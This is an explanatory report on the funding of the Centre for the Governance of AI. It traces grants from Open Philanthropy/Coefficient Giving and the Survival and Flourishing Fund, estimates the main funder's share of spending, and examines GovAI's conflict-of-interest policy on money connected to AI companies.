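# Who funds the Centre for the Governance of AI

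## Identify which organization received the money

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank with offices in London and Washington that studies how governments and companies can handle the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. It publishes research, advises officials and AI companies, and trains newcomers to the field, mostly through three-month fellowships. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, up from about 30 a year earlier, and spent $11.9 million that year, nearly double what it spent in 2024. It hosted 81 fellows in 2025, and about 18,000 people applied that year.

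GovAI is funded by grants and donations. Most of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. For its first eight years, GovAI had no charity of its own, so a university or another charity received the money on its behalf, and funders often recorded the grant under that organization's name.

### From Yale to an independent nonprofit

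The dates below come from GovAI's announcement that it was leaving Oxford and from GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

| From | What GovAI was | Who could take in money for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The Global Politics of AI Research Group, under the political scientist Allan Dafoe | Yale University |
| 2017 | The Governance of AI Program at Oxford | University of Oxford, or Yale while Dafoe still worked there |
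| 2018 | The Centre for the Governance of AI, inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | University of Oxford, or an outside charity acting for the centre |
| 2021 | A nonprofit project with a fiscal sponsor | Effective Ventures, which earlier operated as the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2024 | An independent US nonprofit with a UK subsidiary | GovAI itself |

GovAI might have stayed longer at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute that worked on global catastrophic risks, if Dafoe had not been offered a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both posts, but GovAI could remain an Oxford centre only if he did. GovAI had already been considering a move. It expected "much lower administrative overhead" and new opportunities to expand outside the university, and most of its members already worked at other institutions. In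 its announcement, GovAI mentioned fundraising only as a task ahead, not as a reason for leaving.

When GovAI relaunched, it said the "greater flexibility" of its new structure let it do more to build up the field. The team stayed in Oxford, in the same building as the Future of Humanity Institute and its new fiscal sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that legally receives and holds money for a project without a charity of its own. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), a guide to US practice, describes two common arrangements:

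- **Model A.** The project becomes part of the sponsor. Its staff are the sponsor's employees, its assets belong to the sponsor, and the sponsor has final authority over how the project runs. The usual fee is 10–15% of donations.
- **Model C.** The project remains a separate organization. The sponsor accepts donations for it and passes them on through formal grant agreements, usually for a fee of 4–9%.

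GovAI's arrangement sounds like Model A. Effective Ventures ran its operational functions until 2024, and GovAI writes that it took on "full responsibility and control over its operations" as part of the spin-out. If that reading is right, then from 2021 to 2024 GovAI had a board that could only advise, while legal authority over its budget lay with Effective Ventures, a central institution of effective altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, with reducing risks from advanced AI among its main causes.)

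Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, an entry on a site that collects grant records, lists a 2023 grant of $116,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund distributes money mainly from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. The entry lists Tallinn as the source, GovAI as the project and Effective Ventures Foundation as the receiving charity, so someone who searched only for charities named GovAI would miss the grant.

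When it spun out in 2024, GovAI set up a US entity with 501(c)(3) status, the tax status of an American charity, and this entity wholly controls a UK company. The advisory board became a board of directors, and two of its five members left, including Dafoe. On its website, GovAI omits the sponsored years from its short history and says it left Oxford in 2021 "to become an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit." That was the aim in 2021, but GovAI didn't achieve it until 2024, and its first audit covered its 2024 accounts.

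### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

Good Ventures has the money but no employees. Open Philanthropy's employees look into possible grants and recommend some of them, and then Good Ventures (or sometimes another vehicle, such as a donor-advised fund) makes the award. This is why the phrase "Open Philanthropy recommended a grant" appears throughout Open Philanthropy's database. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, Tuna and Moskovitz fund most of its grantmaking and cover its operating costs. Both sit on its boards, and Tuna chairs them. For most purposes, a grant from Open Philanthropy is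 the same as a grant from Good Ventures, so counting one grant under both names would overstate GovAI's income.

Coefficient Giving adopted its new name on November 18, 2025. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its communications director explains that it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history and now wanted to show that it was open to other donors. People also kept confusing it with better-known organizations. It directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and Tuna, in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, puts the 2025 figure at over $200 million. She and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures.

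Control did not change with the name. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* still lists Tuna as chair of the boards of its two main staff entities and Moskovitz as a member of both. A donor list that shows Open Philanthropy in one year and Coefficient Giving in another therefore shows the same funder, and the new name does not make GovAI's income more diverse. The relaunch does affect anyone tracing old grants, because each of Coefficient Giving's funds now features its own selection of grants in place of the single central database.

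### The money behind the Yale and Oxford years

Some early grants are easy to interpret because the funder named Dafoe's research as the purpose. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, for his work on the global politics of advanced AI. The gifts paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences. They also covered salary, relocation and health insurance costs connected with Dafoe's work at the Future of Humanity Institute over the following year, so some of the money granted to Yale supported work in Oxford. Open Philanthropy later recommended £323,646 ($429,770 at the time) to the University of Oxford for research on the same subject under Dafoe.

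There was at least one other early backer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, recommended $276,000 for a project with Dafoe as its primary investigator. Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) sets out four lines of research:

- Chinese AI research and policy thought
- relations between governments and AI firms
- ways of verifying agreements on AI
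- the properties of AI systems that might guide how states approach governing them

The 2023 date is the web page's. The award must be older, because the institute lists Dafoe at Yale and he had left for DeepMind well before 2023. With the Yale and Oxford gifts, the award brings the early money plainly meant for Dafoe's research to just over $1 million.

The larger sums went to the Future of Humanity Institute as a whole, which makes it harder to trace how much reached AI governance work. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records a grant of £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) in March 2017. The institute planned to put £1 million into reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, a little over a year's spending, and to use the rest for new junior staff. Open Philanthropy did not mention an AI governance program at the time, and one of its reservations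 was that the institute had "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy." It reported only later, in its write-up of the next big award, that its earlier support had helped to fund part of the Governance of AI program, and it gave no figure.

That next award was far bigger. In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13,428,434 over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* gives $12,250,810 as the amount committed, with the remainder dependent on successful hiring. (The ceiling is in pounds and the commitment in dollars, so the gap between them is wider than it looks.) Open Philanthropy revised the amount five times, most recently in January 2021. It named three purposes for the largest pieces of the package:

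- an education and training program under Owen Cotton-Barratt
- staff for biosecurity research
- staff for the Governance of AI program

It did not publish a split, so the record does not show GovAI's share. Dividing the total by three would probably give a poor estimate, because nothing suggests that the parts were equal, and the package also covered other work on AI risk and what the institute called macrostrategy.

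The 2017 and 2018 awards total $14.2 million. GovAI received some of that, but much less than all of it, given everything else the money had to cover. Crediting GovAI with everything the Future of Humanity Institute received would be a worse mistake. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to the institute, totaling $20.4 million, and the other six funded things like doctoral positions, an economist survey and a program for early-career researchers.

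In 2017 the institute's other funders included the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust, the Future of Life Institute and several individuals, and most of its money came from academic grants. Some of this other funding may have reached the AI governance researchers indirectly, through shared staff or overheads. Open Philanthropy's figures would not show this, so they are a poor basis for estimating what fraction of GovAI's early budget any one donor paid.

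### The May 2020 grant

Open Philanthropy started funding GovAI at least three years before the first grant it lists under GovAI's own name, which was for $450,000 in 2020. Someone who started from that grant would wrongly conclude that the funding began four years after GovAI was founded.

Open Philanthropy recommended even this grant "via the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative" (BERI) rather than directly to GovAI, which was still part of Oxford. The grant was labelled general support, so GovAI could spend the money on anything within its mission. GovAI intended to pay for a visit by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher.

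BERI is a nonprofit that, as Open Philanthropy describes it, provides services and support to university-based research groups. Open Philanthropy did not explain why it used BERI in this case, but a likely reason is that BERI offers help that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels," according to a later grant description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*. That help could well include bringing in visiting researchers at short notice. Other donors also gave through BERI. In the first half of 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recorded $17,000 from the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb for GovAI, and Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* lists BERI as the receiving charity. GovAI belonged to Oxford and was never legally part of BERI, which only handled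 particular grants for it.

Good Ventures' database also lists the $450,000. Its entry, *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support*, dates the award to May 2020 and otherwise repeats Open Philanthropy's description almost word for word. Both entries describe the same grant, which Good Ventures funded on Open Philanthropy's advice to benefit GovAI, with BERI as intermediary.

A committee set the amount of GovAI's grant. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes an experiment in which Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisors together decided grant sizes for some of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community. Members read material from the organizations, met to discuss it, and then each voted on how to divide a set budget among the grantees, with the option of saving part of it for later. Each grantee received the average of the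 members' votes. Open Philanthropy preferred averaging to a majority or consensus decision because it left room for individual judgment. It ended the committee in February 2022 and handed the work to two of its grantmaking teams.

As a result, no published argument explains why GovAI received $450,000 rather than half or twice as much. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was highly uncertain how much to give these organizations, that it was not providing as much oversight and vetting as it ideally would, and that individual donors sometimes seemed to think its investigations went deeper than they did. The size of the 2020 grant is therefore weak evidence of how closely Open Philanthropy had examined GovAI's work. By its own account, Open Philanthropy gave grantees like GovAI too little scrutiny, which is some reason to doubt that it was steering their research in any detail.

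## Add up the grants and compare them with the budget

The money is easier to trace from May 2020, when Open Philanthropy started recording awards under GovAI's own name. By June 2025 it had recorded twelve, worth just under $16.8 million in total.

| Date | Award | Running total | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $450,000 | $450,000 | Through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | $2,987,600 | Over two years, through the Centre for Effective Altruism |
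| September 2022 | $50,532 | $3,038,132 | Workshop on compute (computing power) strategy |
| September 2022 | $19,200 | $3,057,332 | Research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | $6,057,332 | Includes $1.5 million added in 2024 |
| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | $8,557,332 | |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | $9,157,332 | |
| November 2024 | $400,000 | $9,557,332 | Over two years |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | $12,552,539 | Two grants recorded as one |
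| February 2025 | $441,613 | $12,994,152 | Field-building |
| May 2025 | $1,000,000 | $13,994,152 | |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | $16,794,152 | |

The first ten amounts match Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to GovAI. The other database has an entry for the June 2025 award, Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025), which also mentions support in May 2025 without giving the amount. The months for the two small 2022 grants come from Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*.

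At least $12.7 million of this, about three quarters, was general support. The rest is less restricted than it sounds. Open Philanthropy labelled the December 2021 grant as field-building, but wrote that GovAI intended to use it "to conduct AI governance research and to develop a talent pipeline". Good Ventures describes the general support of June 2025 in the same words, and those two activities are most of what GovAI does. Only the awards for the workshop and the research assistant, which total less than $70,000, are clearly tied to something narrower.

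Nearly two thirds of the money, $10.7 million, dates from the nine months between October 2024 and June 2025, around the time GovAI left its fiscal sponsor and became an independent charity. The change did not reduce funding from its main funder.

The June 2025 award is probably not the last. GovAI planned to expand its research team by 25–50% in 2026 and to host around 100 fellows. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, made about $400 million of public AI safety grants in 2025 and might give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 overview of grantmakers in the field. GovAI's $7.2 million was less than 2% of the 2025 figure. The bulletin also notes that some of Coefficient Giving's grants are not public, so the total of $16.8 million is best read as a minimum.

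### How a tally goes wrong

The awards on Open Philanthropy's own list, in a copy saved in November 2025, add up to $13.0 million. That copy ended with the February 2025 awards and left out those from May and June, which come to $3.8 million, more than a fifth of the full total.

The 2023 grant is also easy to miscount because its listed amount changed. Open Philanthropy listed it as $1,500,000 after an update in March 2024 and as $3,000,000 after another in July 2024, the figure given in Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* (2023). A tally made in the spring of 2024 would therefore be $1.5 million too low, even if it included every grant. The award date stayed at May 2023, although Open Philanthropy evidently decided on half of the money in 2024.

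Removing duplicates can also remove real grants. Open Philanthropy made two awards in November 2024, of $600,000 and $400,000, both titled "GovAI — General Support (November 2024)." Keeping only one row per title would drop one of them. Rounding creates a similar risk in Longterm Wiki, which lists the December 2021 and October 2024 awards as $2.5 million each, and the May 2023 award and the larger February 2025 award as $3 million each.

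The larger February 2025 entry can cause the opposite mistake, counting the same money twice. Open Philanthropy explains that the $2,995,207 was two grants added together, so a total that included both this entry and the separate grants would be too high.

Open Philanthropy's write-ups usually mention the previous award, which makes them a useful check for missing grants. Open Philanthropy wrote that the October 2024 grant followed its May 2023 support, which suggests that it made no other large award in the 17 months between them. The check can miss small grants, since the May 2023 write-up refers back to December 2021 and omits both small grants made in 2022.

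Even a complete list of grants doesn't show how much GovAI received in a particular year. The December 2021 grant and the $400,000 grant from November 2024 each covered two years, according to Open Philanthropy, but both appear in full under the date of the award.

### The other donors

After Open Philanthropy, the donor with the clearest public record is the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It recorded $17,000 for GovAI in 2021 and $116,000 in 2023 (see above), plus $5,000 from Tallinn in the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). These grants total $138,000 before 2025, less than Open Philanthropy gave in any single year except 2022.

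The 2025 entry looks much bigger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $756,000 for GovAI, and Longterm Wiki repeats the figure as its headline amount. But it has two parts:

- **$60,000** was a "speculation grant," which the fund awards before its evaluators have finished their work.
- **$696,000** was a matching pledge. Tallinn pays it only if other people donate to GovAI, and only up to that limit.

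The unconditional part of the award was less than a tenth of the announced total. How much GovAI must raise to claim the rest depends on the matching rate, which the fund did not publish alongside the award. At the fund's example rates of 0.5, 1 and 3, GovAI would need almost $1.4 million, $696,000 or $232,000 from others. The fund gave applicants a boost in its calculations if they agreed to matching, so it would probably have recommended a smaller grant if GovAI had asked for unconditional money.

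The fund reached $756,000 through an unusual process. Each evaluator enters a curve for every applicant, showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. Tallinn enters curves for how far to defer to each evaluator. Software turns all the curves into suggested amounts, which the evaluators discuss and revise. In 2025 there were twelve evaluators, divided into the Main, Fairness and Freedom tracks, plus a simulated thirteenth whose curves were the average of the others'.

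| Source of the recommendation | Amount for GovAI |
|---|---|
| Main track | $0 |
| Freedom track | $7,000 |
| Fairness track | $318,000 |
| Simulated average evaluator | $431,000 |

More than half of GovAI's recommendation came from the simulated average, which accounted for only about a tenth of the money in the whole round. This is probably because many evaluators thought fairly well of GovAI but few ranked it near the top of their lists.

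Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an evaluator in the Main track, sits on GovAI's board. His track recommended nothing for GovAI, so there is no sign that he steered money towards it. But the average draws on all twelve evaluators, so his ratings would have had a small influence on the $431,000 unless he abstained from rating GovAI.

Much less is public about the other donors. GovAI wrote that it received "large donations" in 2024, some of them anonymous. Besides Open Philanthropy, it named Frank Batten IV, the Waking Up Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, and said the list was incomplete. For 2025, GovAI thanked Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and many donors on Giving What We Can and Every.org, two websites where the public can give to charities. It did not say how much any named donor gave in either year. The Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research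 and the Fickel Family Foundation have also supported GovAI.

Some of these names need care, because the name on a donor list isn't always the person who supplied the money:

- Longview mainly advises wealthy philanthropists, and most of the money it moves goes out as recommendations to them, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. A gift credited to Longview may really be a client's.
- The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and specializes in grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, so its support for GovAI was probably small. Tallinn is among its backers: in the second half of 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $564,000 from him for it. A dollar of his could therefore reach GovAI under either fund's name.
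- The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, has since operated as Polaris Ventures and is now called Macroscopic. A search for its current name would miss older gifts.

The anonymous donors are the biggest problem. GovAI classed their 2024 gifts as large, but outsiders can't tell whether the donors are connected to its other funders or to AI companies.

### What GovAI spent

GovAI's expenses were about $3.9 million in 2023, $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025, or roughly $21.9 million over the three years.

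Staff costs were about 60% of the budget in both 2024 and 2025. The budget nearly doubled between those years, and spending on facilities and equipment rose from about $0.6 million (10% of the budget) to about $2.4 million (about 20%). That rise accounts for around 30% of the growth in total spending. Some of it was the one-off cost of fitting out the new London office, so the 2025 total is a little higher than GovAI's normal running costs at its current size.

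GovAI's first Form 990, the annual tax return that US charities normally file, understates its spending. The return covers only the new legal entity, so its expenses are far below those in the annual report. Effective Ventures sponsored GovAI for part of 2024, and the money it paid out on GovAI's behalf belongs in its own accounts. Dividing Open Philanthropy's awards by the expenses on GovAI's return would make GovAI look much more dependent on Open Philanthropy than it was.

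### Open Philanthropy's share

GovAI does not publish its income by donor, so outsiders can't calculate Open Philanthropy's share. The next best option is to compare Open Philanthropy's awards with GovAI's spending. The last column in this table moves $1.5 million of the 2023 grant into 2024, when Open Philanthropy increased the grant.

| Year | Expenses | Awards dated that year | Awards as % of expenses | After moving $1.5 million to 2024 |
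|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | $3.0 million | 77% | 38% |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | $3.5 million | 58% | 82% |
| 2025 | $11.9 million | $7.2 million | 61% | 61% |
| All three | $21.9 million | $13.7 million | 63% | 63% |

The figures for single years are nearly useless. Changing one grant lowers the 2023 figure from 77% to 38% and determines whether 2024 appears to be the least or most dependent year. The three-year figure of 63% is steadier because most of the money that moves between years stays within the period.

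The 63% ratio depends on when GovAI spent the grants. The December 2021 grant ran for two years, so about half of it was for the period from late 2022 to late 2023. Adding that half, $1.27 million, raises the ratio to 69%. Open Philanthropy awarded $2.8 million in June 2025, and GovAI may have kept some or all of it for 2026. If GovAI spent none of it in 2025, the original 63% falls to 50%.

The ratio could also differ from the share of income because GovAI may have raised more than it spent, which is quite plausible for an organization that was hiring quickly and had just signed up for a larger office. But the $13.7 million would be less than half of GovAI's income only if GovAI had raised more than $27.5 million over the three years, $5.6 million more than it spent.

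GovAI has said that most of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Because GovAI can see its own accounts, its statement is better evidence than any estimate from public grants. The estimate is consistent with it and narrows "most" to probably somewhere between half and 70% in recent years. Someone who read only Open Philanthropy's database, which lists no other donors, might assume a much higher share, 90% or more.

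Open Philanthropy's awards leave between $6.9 million and $8.1 million of GovAI's spending over three years uncovered, depending on whether half of the December 2021 grant counts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's awards in the same years cover less than $0.9 million of that, even if GovAI claimed the whole matching pledge. At least $6 million therefore can't be matched to donations with published amounts. Longview, the Waking Up Foundation, Batten and the anonymous donors probably supplied much of it, and GovAI may have drawn on savings. Some could also be unpublished money from Coefficient Giving, in which case its true share is higher than 69%.

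## Check what the policy on company money covers

GovAI's entire policy on company money is that it "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations." For now, that rules out a donation from Google or OpenAI, but GovAI can and does take money from people who own shares in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose fortunes funded most of GovAI's recorded grants, were both early investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

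### What GovAI promises

The sentence comes from a short statement on funding and conflicts of interest, in which GovAI also makes two broader commitments:

- It will not accept donations that it believes might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work.
- It asks team members and affiliates to step back from decisions in which they have a moderate or strong conflict of interest. If the conflict is strong, it also asks them not to give opinions or any other input that could bias the decision.

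GovAI describes only what it "currently" does, so it could start taking company money tomorrow without breaking its policy. It hasn't promised to hold a board vote or announce the change first. Its promise to refuse compromising donations has no such time limit, but that promise depends on whether GovAI itself believes a donation would be compromising, and it gives no criteria. GovAI also doesn't explain what makes a conflict moderate or strong, or who decides. Ben Garfinkel, the director, probably decides, since he has the final say on most decisions.

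The statement is also out of date. A copy saved in May 2026 still described Effective Ventures as GovAI's fiscal sponsor and Allan Dafoe as chair of its advisory board. GovAI had reported more than a year earlier, in its annual report for 2024, that both arrangements had ended.

GovAI does not appear to have published a newer version. In November 2026 its website footer linked to a privacy policy and a cookie policy, but not to a conflict-of-interest policy. In the privacy policy, GovAI (2026) mentions collecting information from public sources for "donor due diligence," so it probably looks into some of its donors. It doesn't explain why it would turn a donor down.

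GovAI's practice seems to match the old rule. It named no AI company among its funders for 2024 or 2025, although outsiders can't check whether any of the anonymous gifts came from one.

### The argument over Dafoe's job at DeepMind

GovAI wrote the policy after a public argument about its founder. When it announced in 2021 that it was leaving Oxford, it said Dafoe would continue as a co-leader while working at DeepMind. A commenter called ofer objected on the Effective Altruism Forum.

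DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and many ways of regulating AI could affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda at the time included the question of when and how states should exert control over AI companies. With a DeepMind employee as co-leader, ofer argued, GovAI would have a severe conflict of interest over anything it did on regulation, and also over anything it avoided doing. (The commenter first wrote that Alphabet had a legal duty to try to maximize its share price, and withdrew this in January 2022, adding that the main points still stood.)

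GovAI replied that it would continue to study regulation. It said its policy work had mostly been cautious and had rarely taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. It had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest, but it expected people to recuse themselves from decisions where they had a clear conflict, such as ranking AI labs by how responsible they were. It was also aiming for a board with no majority from industry, policy or academia.

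Stepping back can work for a single decision, such as whether to publish that ranking. It helps much less with the problem ofer raised, because if nobody proposes a research topic, there is no decision to step back from.

Dafoe had planned to co-lead GovAI, but by the time it published its policy, Garfinkel was director and Dafoe chaired the advisory board while serving as DeepMind's head of long-term AI strategy and governance. This role was smaller but still substantial. The board's recommendations weren't binding, but GovAI had committed to following them. GovAI acknowledged that dual roles like Dafoe's needed careful attention. The policy left out the limit on any one group's share of the board.

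Dafoe left the board in 2024, so his conflict of interest matters mainly for judging the work GovAI did before then.

In the first version of its policy, GovAI wrote that it did "not currently accept funding from private companies." The forum commenter wanted GovAI to rule out such funding in the future too, because the possibility of getting company money later could influence its work now. GovAI didn't do this and kept "currently" in the policy. Another suggestion on the forum was to accept money from outside effective altruism only if every board member approved, which would have treated money from effective altruists as safe by default.

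GovAI did change two other terms. It replaced "private companies" with "for-profit organisations," which clearly includes companies listed on a stock exchange, a point ofer had asked about. It also replaced "funding" with "donations," which makes the rule narrower. A consulting fee or payment for a commissioned report could count as funding but normally not as a donation. GovAI may not have intended any difference, but read literally, the later version allows companies to pay for services.

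### Which gifts the ban would stop

| Possible gift | Does the ban on for-profit donations apply? |
|---|---|
| A donation from an AI company | Yes, for as long as GovAI keeps the ban |
| A grant from a fund that an AI company owns | Probably |
| A grant from a nonprofit linked to an AI company | No |
| A gift from an AI company's employee | No, but it might apply to matching money from the company |
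| A grant from a donor who owns shares in an AI company | No |

Only the first case is completely clear from the wording. GovAI has in effect settled the last one too, by naming Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders in the same policy. Where the ban doesn't apply, the only protection is GovAI's promise to refuse money it believes might compromise its work.

The second and third cases show that whether the ban applies depends on the funder's legal form. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, which might make "large donations to traditional nonprofits," according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) calculates that the stake was worth about $74 billion a month later. Anthropic set up the fund as a company that it owns outright, so a grant from the fund would look very much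 like a donation from a for-profit organization. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with a stake in OpenAI, so the ban wouldn't apply to its grants, though they would raise much the same worry about influence.

Gifts from employees could soon become a practical problem. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its program for donating shares, according to Canelakes. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion. About 70% of the money in these employee gifts would therefore come from the company.

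Suppose an Anthropic employee gave GovAI $100,000 and the company added $300,000. GovAI could accept the employee's money, but its ban would require it to refuse Anthropic's if the company paid directly. If both parts went through a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity, from which the donor recommends grants), the charity would be the legal donor and the ban wouldn't apply to either part. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so GovAI still has time to decide how to handle such gifts.

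### Funders who invested in Anthropic

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a board observer, who could attend board meetings but not vote. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article from November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. According to the article, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

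The transfer addresses personal gain but possibly not the effect on grants. If the nonprofit supports Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, the money available for groups like GovAI still depends partly on Anthropic's share price. Until early 2025, the couple held the stake themselves while their foundation was funding GovAI.

Moskovitz had also donated to OpenAI in its early days, before falling out with its leaders. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, was on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had since hired him. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. A rule about who may donate to GovAI does not address such ties between its funders and AI companies.

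Tallinn's investment in Anthropic has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). He can therefore gain from Anthropic's growth and, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, fund research on how to regulate the company.

Both men have publicly argued for measures that would probably hurt their investment. Moskovitz told the New York Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing." In December 2026 Tallinn told the BBC that AI training should pause (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). So neither seems likely to push GovAI to protect Anthropic's share price. But GovAI's researchers might still go easy on Anthropic without being asked, because they know who their funders are.

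GovAI's policy doesn't require donors to declare their investments, and its recusal rule applies to team members and affiliates, not donors. GovAI could improve the policy fairly easily by asking large donors to list any major holdings in AI companies and publishing the answers.

### Ties that don't involve donations

GovAI works closely with the companies whose money it declines. In 2024 it gave some of them feedback on their safety frameworks, which set out how much risk an AI company will accept and how it will stay below that level. GovAI described this kind of help as "another focus" of its work in 2025 and hoped to considerably improve its research and advice for companies in 2026. It hasn't named the companies, so readers of its research on safety frameworks can't tell which ones it has advised.

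GovAI also mentions "bespoke analysis" for the private sector on its website, but doesn't say there whether companies pay for it. If they do, the switch from "funding" to "donations" would matter, because a fee is not a donation. The best place to check is GovAI's Form 990, which has a separate section for income from services.

Even unpaid advice could make GovAI more reluctant to criticize a company, since the company can stop asking for it. Companies might also care about GovAI's influence. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice on advanced AI, which details how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. GovAI was advising companies on their safety plans while he was helping to write the code.

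There is some evidence that these relationships have not silenced GovAI. Its researchers published a rubric for grading companies' safety frameworks in 2024, and in 2025 they raised concerns about policies that let a company weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor's release. Advising companies may also improve the research by showing GovAI's staff how the frameworks work in practice.

GovAI is also tied to AI companies through the jobs its fellows take. Some fellows who finished its program in 2025 joined Google DeepMind, Anthropic or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and at least one of its year-long research scholars went to Microsoft. Others joined governments and think tanks. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing, but GovAI doesn't report what share of them work for AI companies. A fellow who hopes to work at Anthropic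 has a reason to be careful about criticizing it, regardless of who paid for the fellowship.

### Rules at other institutes

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has a rule that is stricter than GovAI's in some ways. It does not accept "primary funding" from companies or governments, and it takes no money from political parties. Its rule also has no qualifier like "currently," which limits GovAI's rule to the present. But "primary" seems to leave room for smaller corporate gifts, which GovAI's rule would exclude.

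The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, is much more open to company money than GovAI. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft supported it from the start, and companies that join as partners contribute every year. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, its board must have equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits, but directors do not decide the findings of individual projects. It treats its main corporate funding as general support, which a company cannot tie to a particular program or give in exchange for services. GovAI is stricter about who may donate, but its policy has no equivalent rule against giving money in exchange for services.

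## Judge whether reliance on a few like-minded donors matters

One funder probably pays for between 50% and 70% of GovAI's work, and several of its other known donors share that funder's concern about catastrophic risks from AI. People who object to this may worry that GovAI could lose the money and shrink, that donors could influence which topics it studies, or that the same donors could fund so many institutes that policymakers mistake one outlook for a broad consensus. The last worry has the most evidence, though little of it is about GovAI itself.

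### Losing the main funder

In its annual report for 2024, GovAI wrote that it expected to hire a professional fundraiser in 2025 to reduce its reliance on "the relatively small number of donors who currently support our work."

There is little sign that this happened. In its report for 2025, GovAI named new operations staff, including two hiring specialists, an office manager and a general counsel, but no fundraiser. It did not repeat the goal of finding more donors in its plans for 2026. The three funders it named had all supported it before. GovAI did add a second website for public donations and a "development" email address. "Development" is the usual nonprofit word for fundraising, so someone may be doing the job under another title.

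Losing Coefficient Giving would hurt GovAI more now than it would have in the past. At its 2025 level of spending, GovAI would have to find roughly $6–8 million a year from elsewhere. It has moved into a larger London office, planned an office in Washington and built an operations team that can support up to 30 more staff. The costs of this expansion are hard to cut quickly. GovAI's annual report gives no figure for reserves, so readers can't tell how many months it could keep going without that funding.

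On the other hand, Coefficient Giving is expanding fast. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports funding of $168 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. A sudden withdrawal therefore looks unlikely in the next year or two.

But a funder can change its priorities while its budget grows. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited applications for AI governance work and was meant to stay open indefinitely. Coefficient Giving closed it in January 2026 so its staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves. The closure probably didn't affect GovAI, since existing grantees can go straight to the person who handled their last grant.

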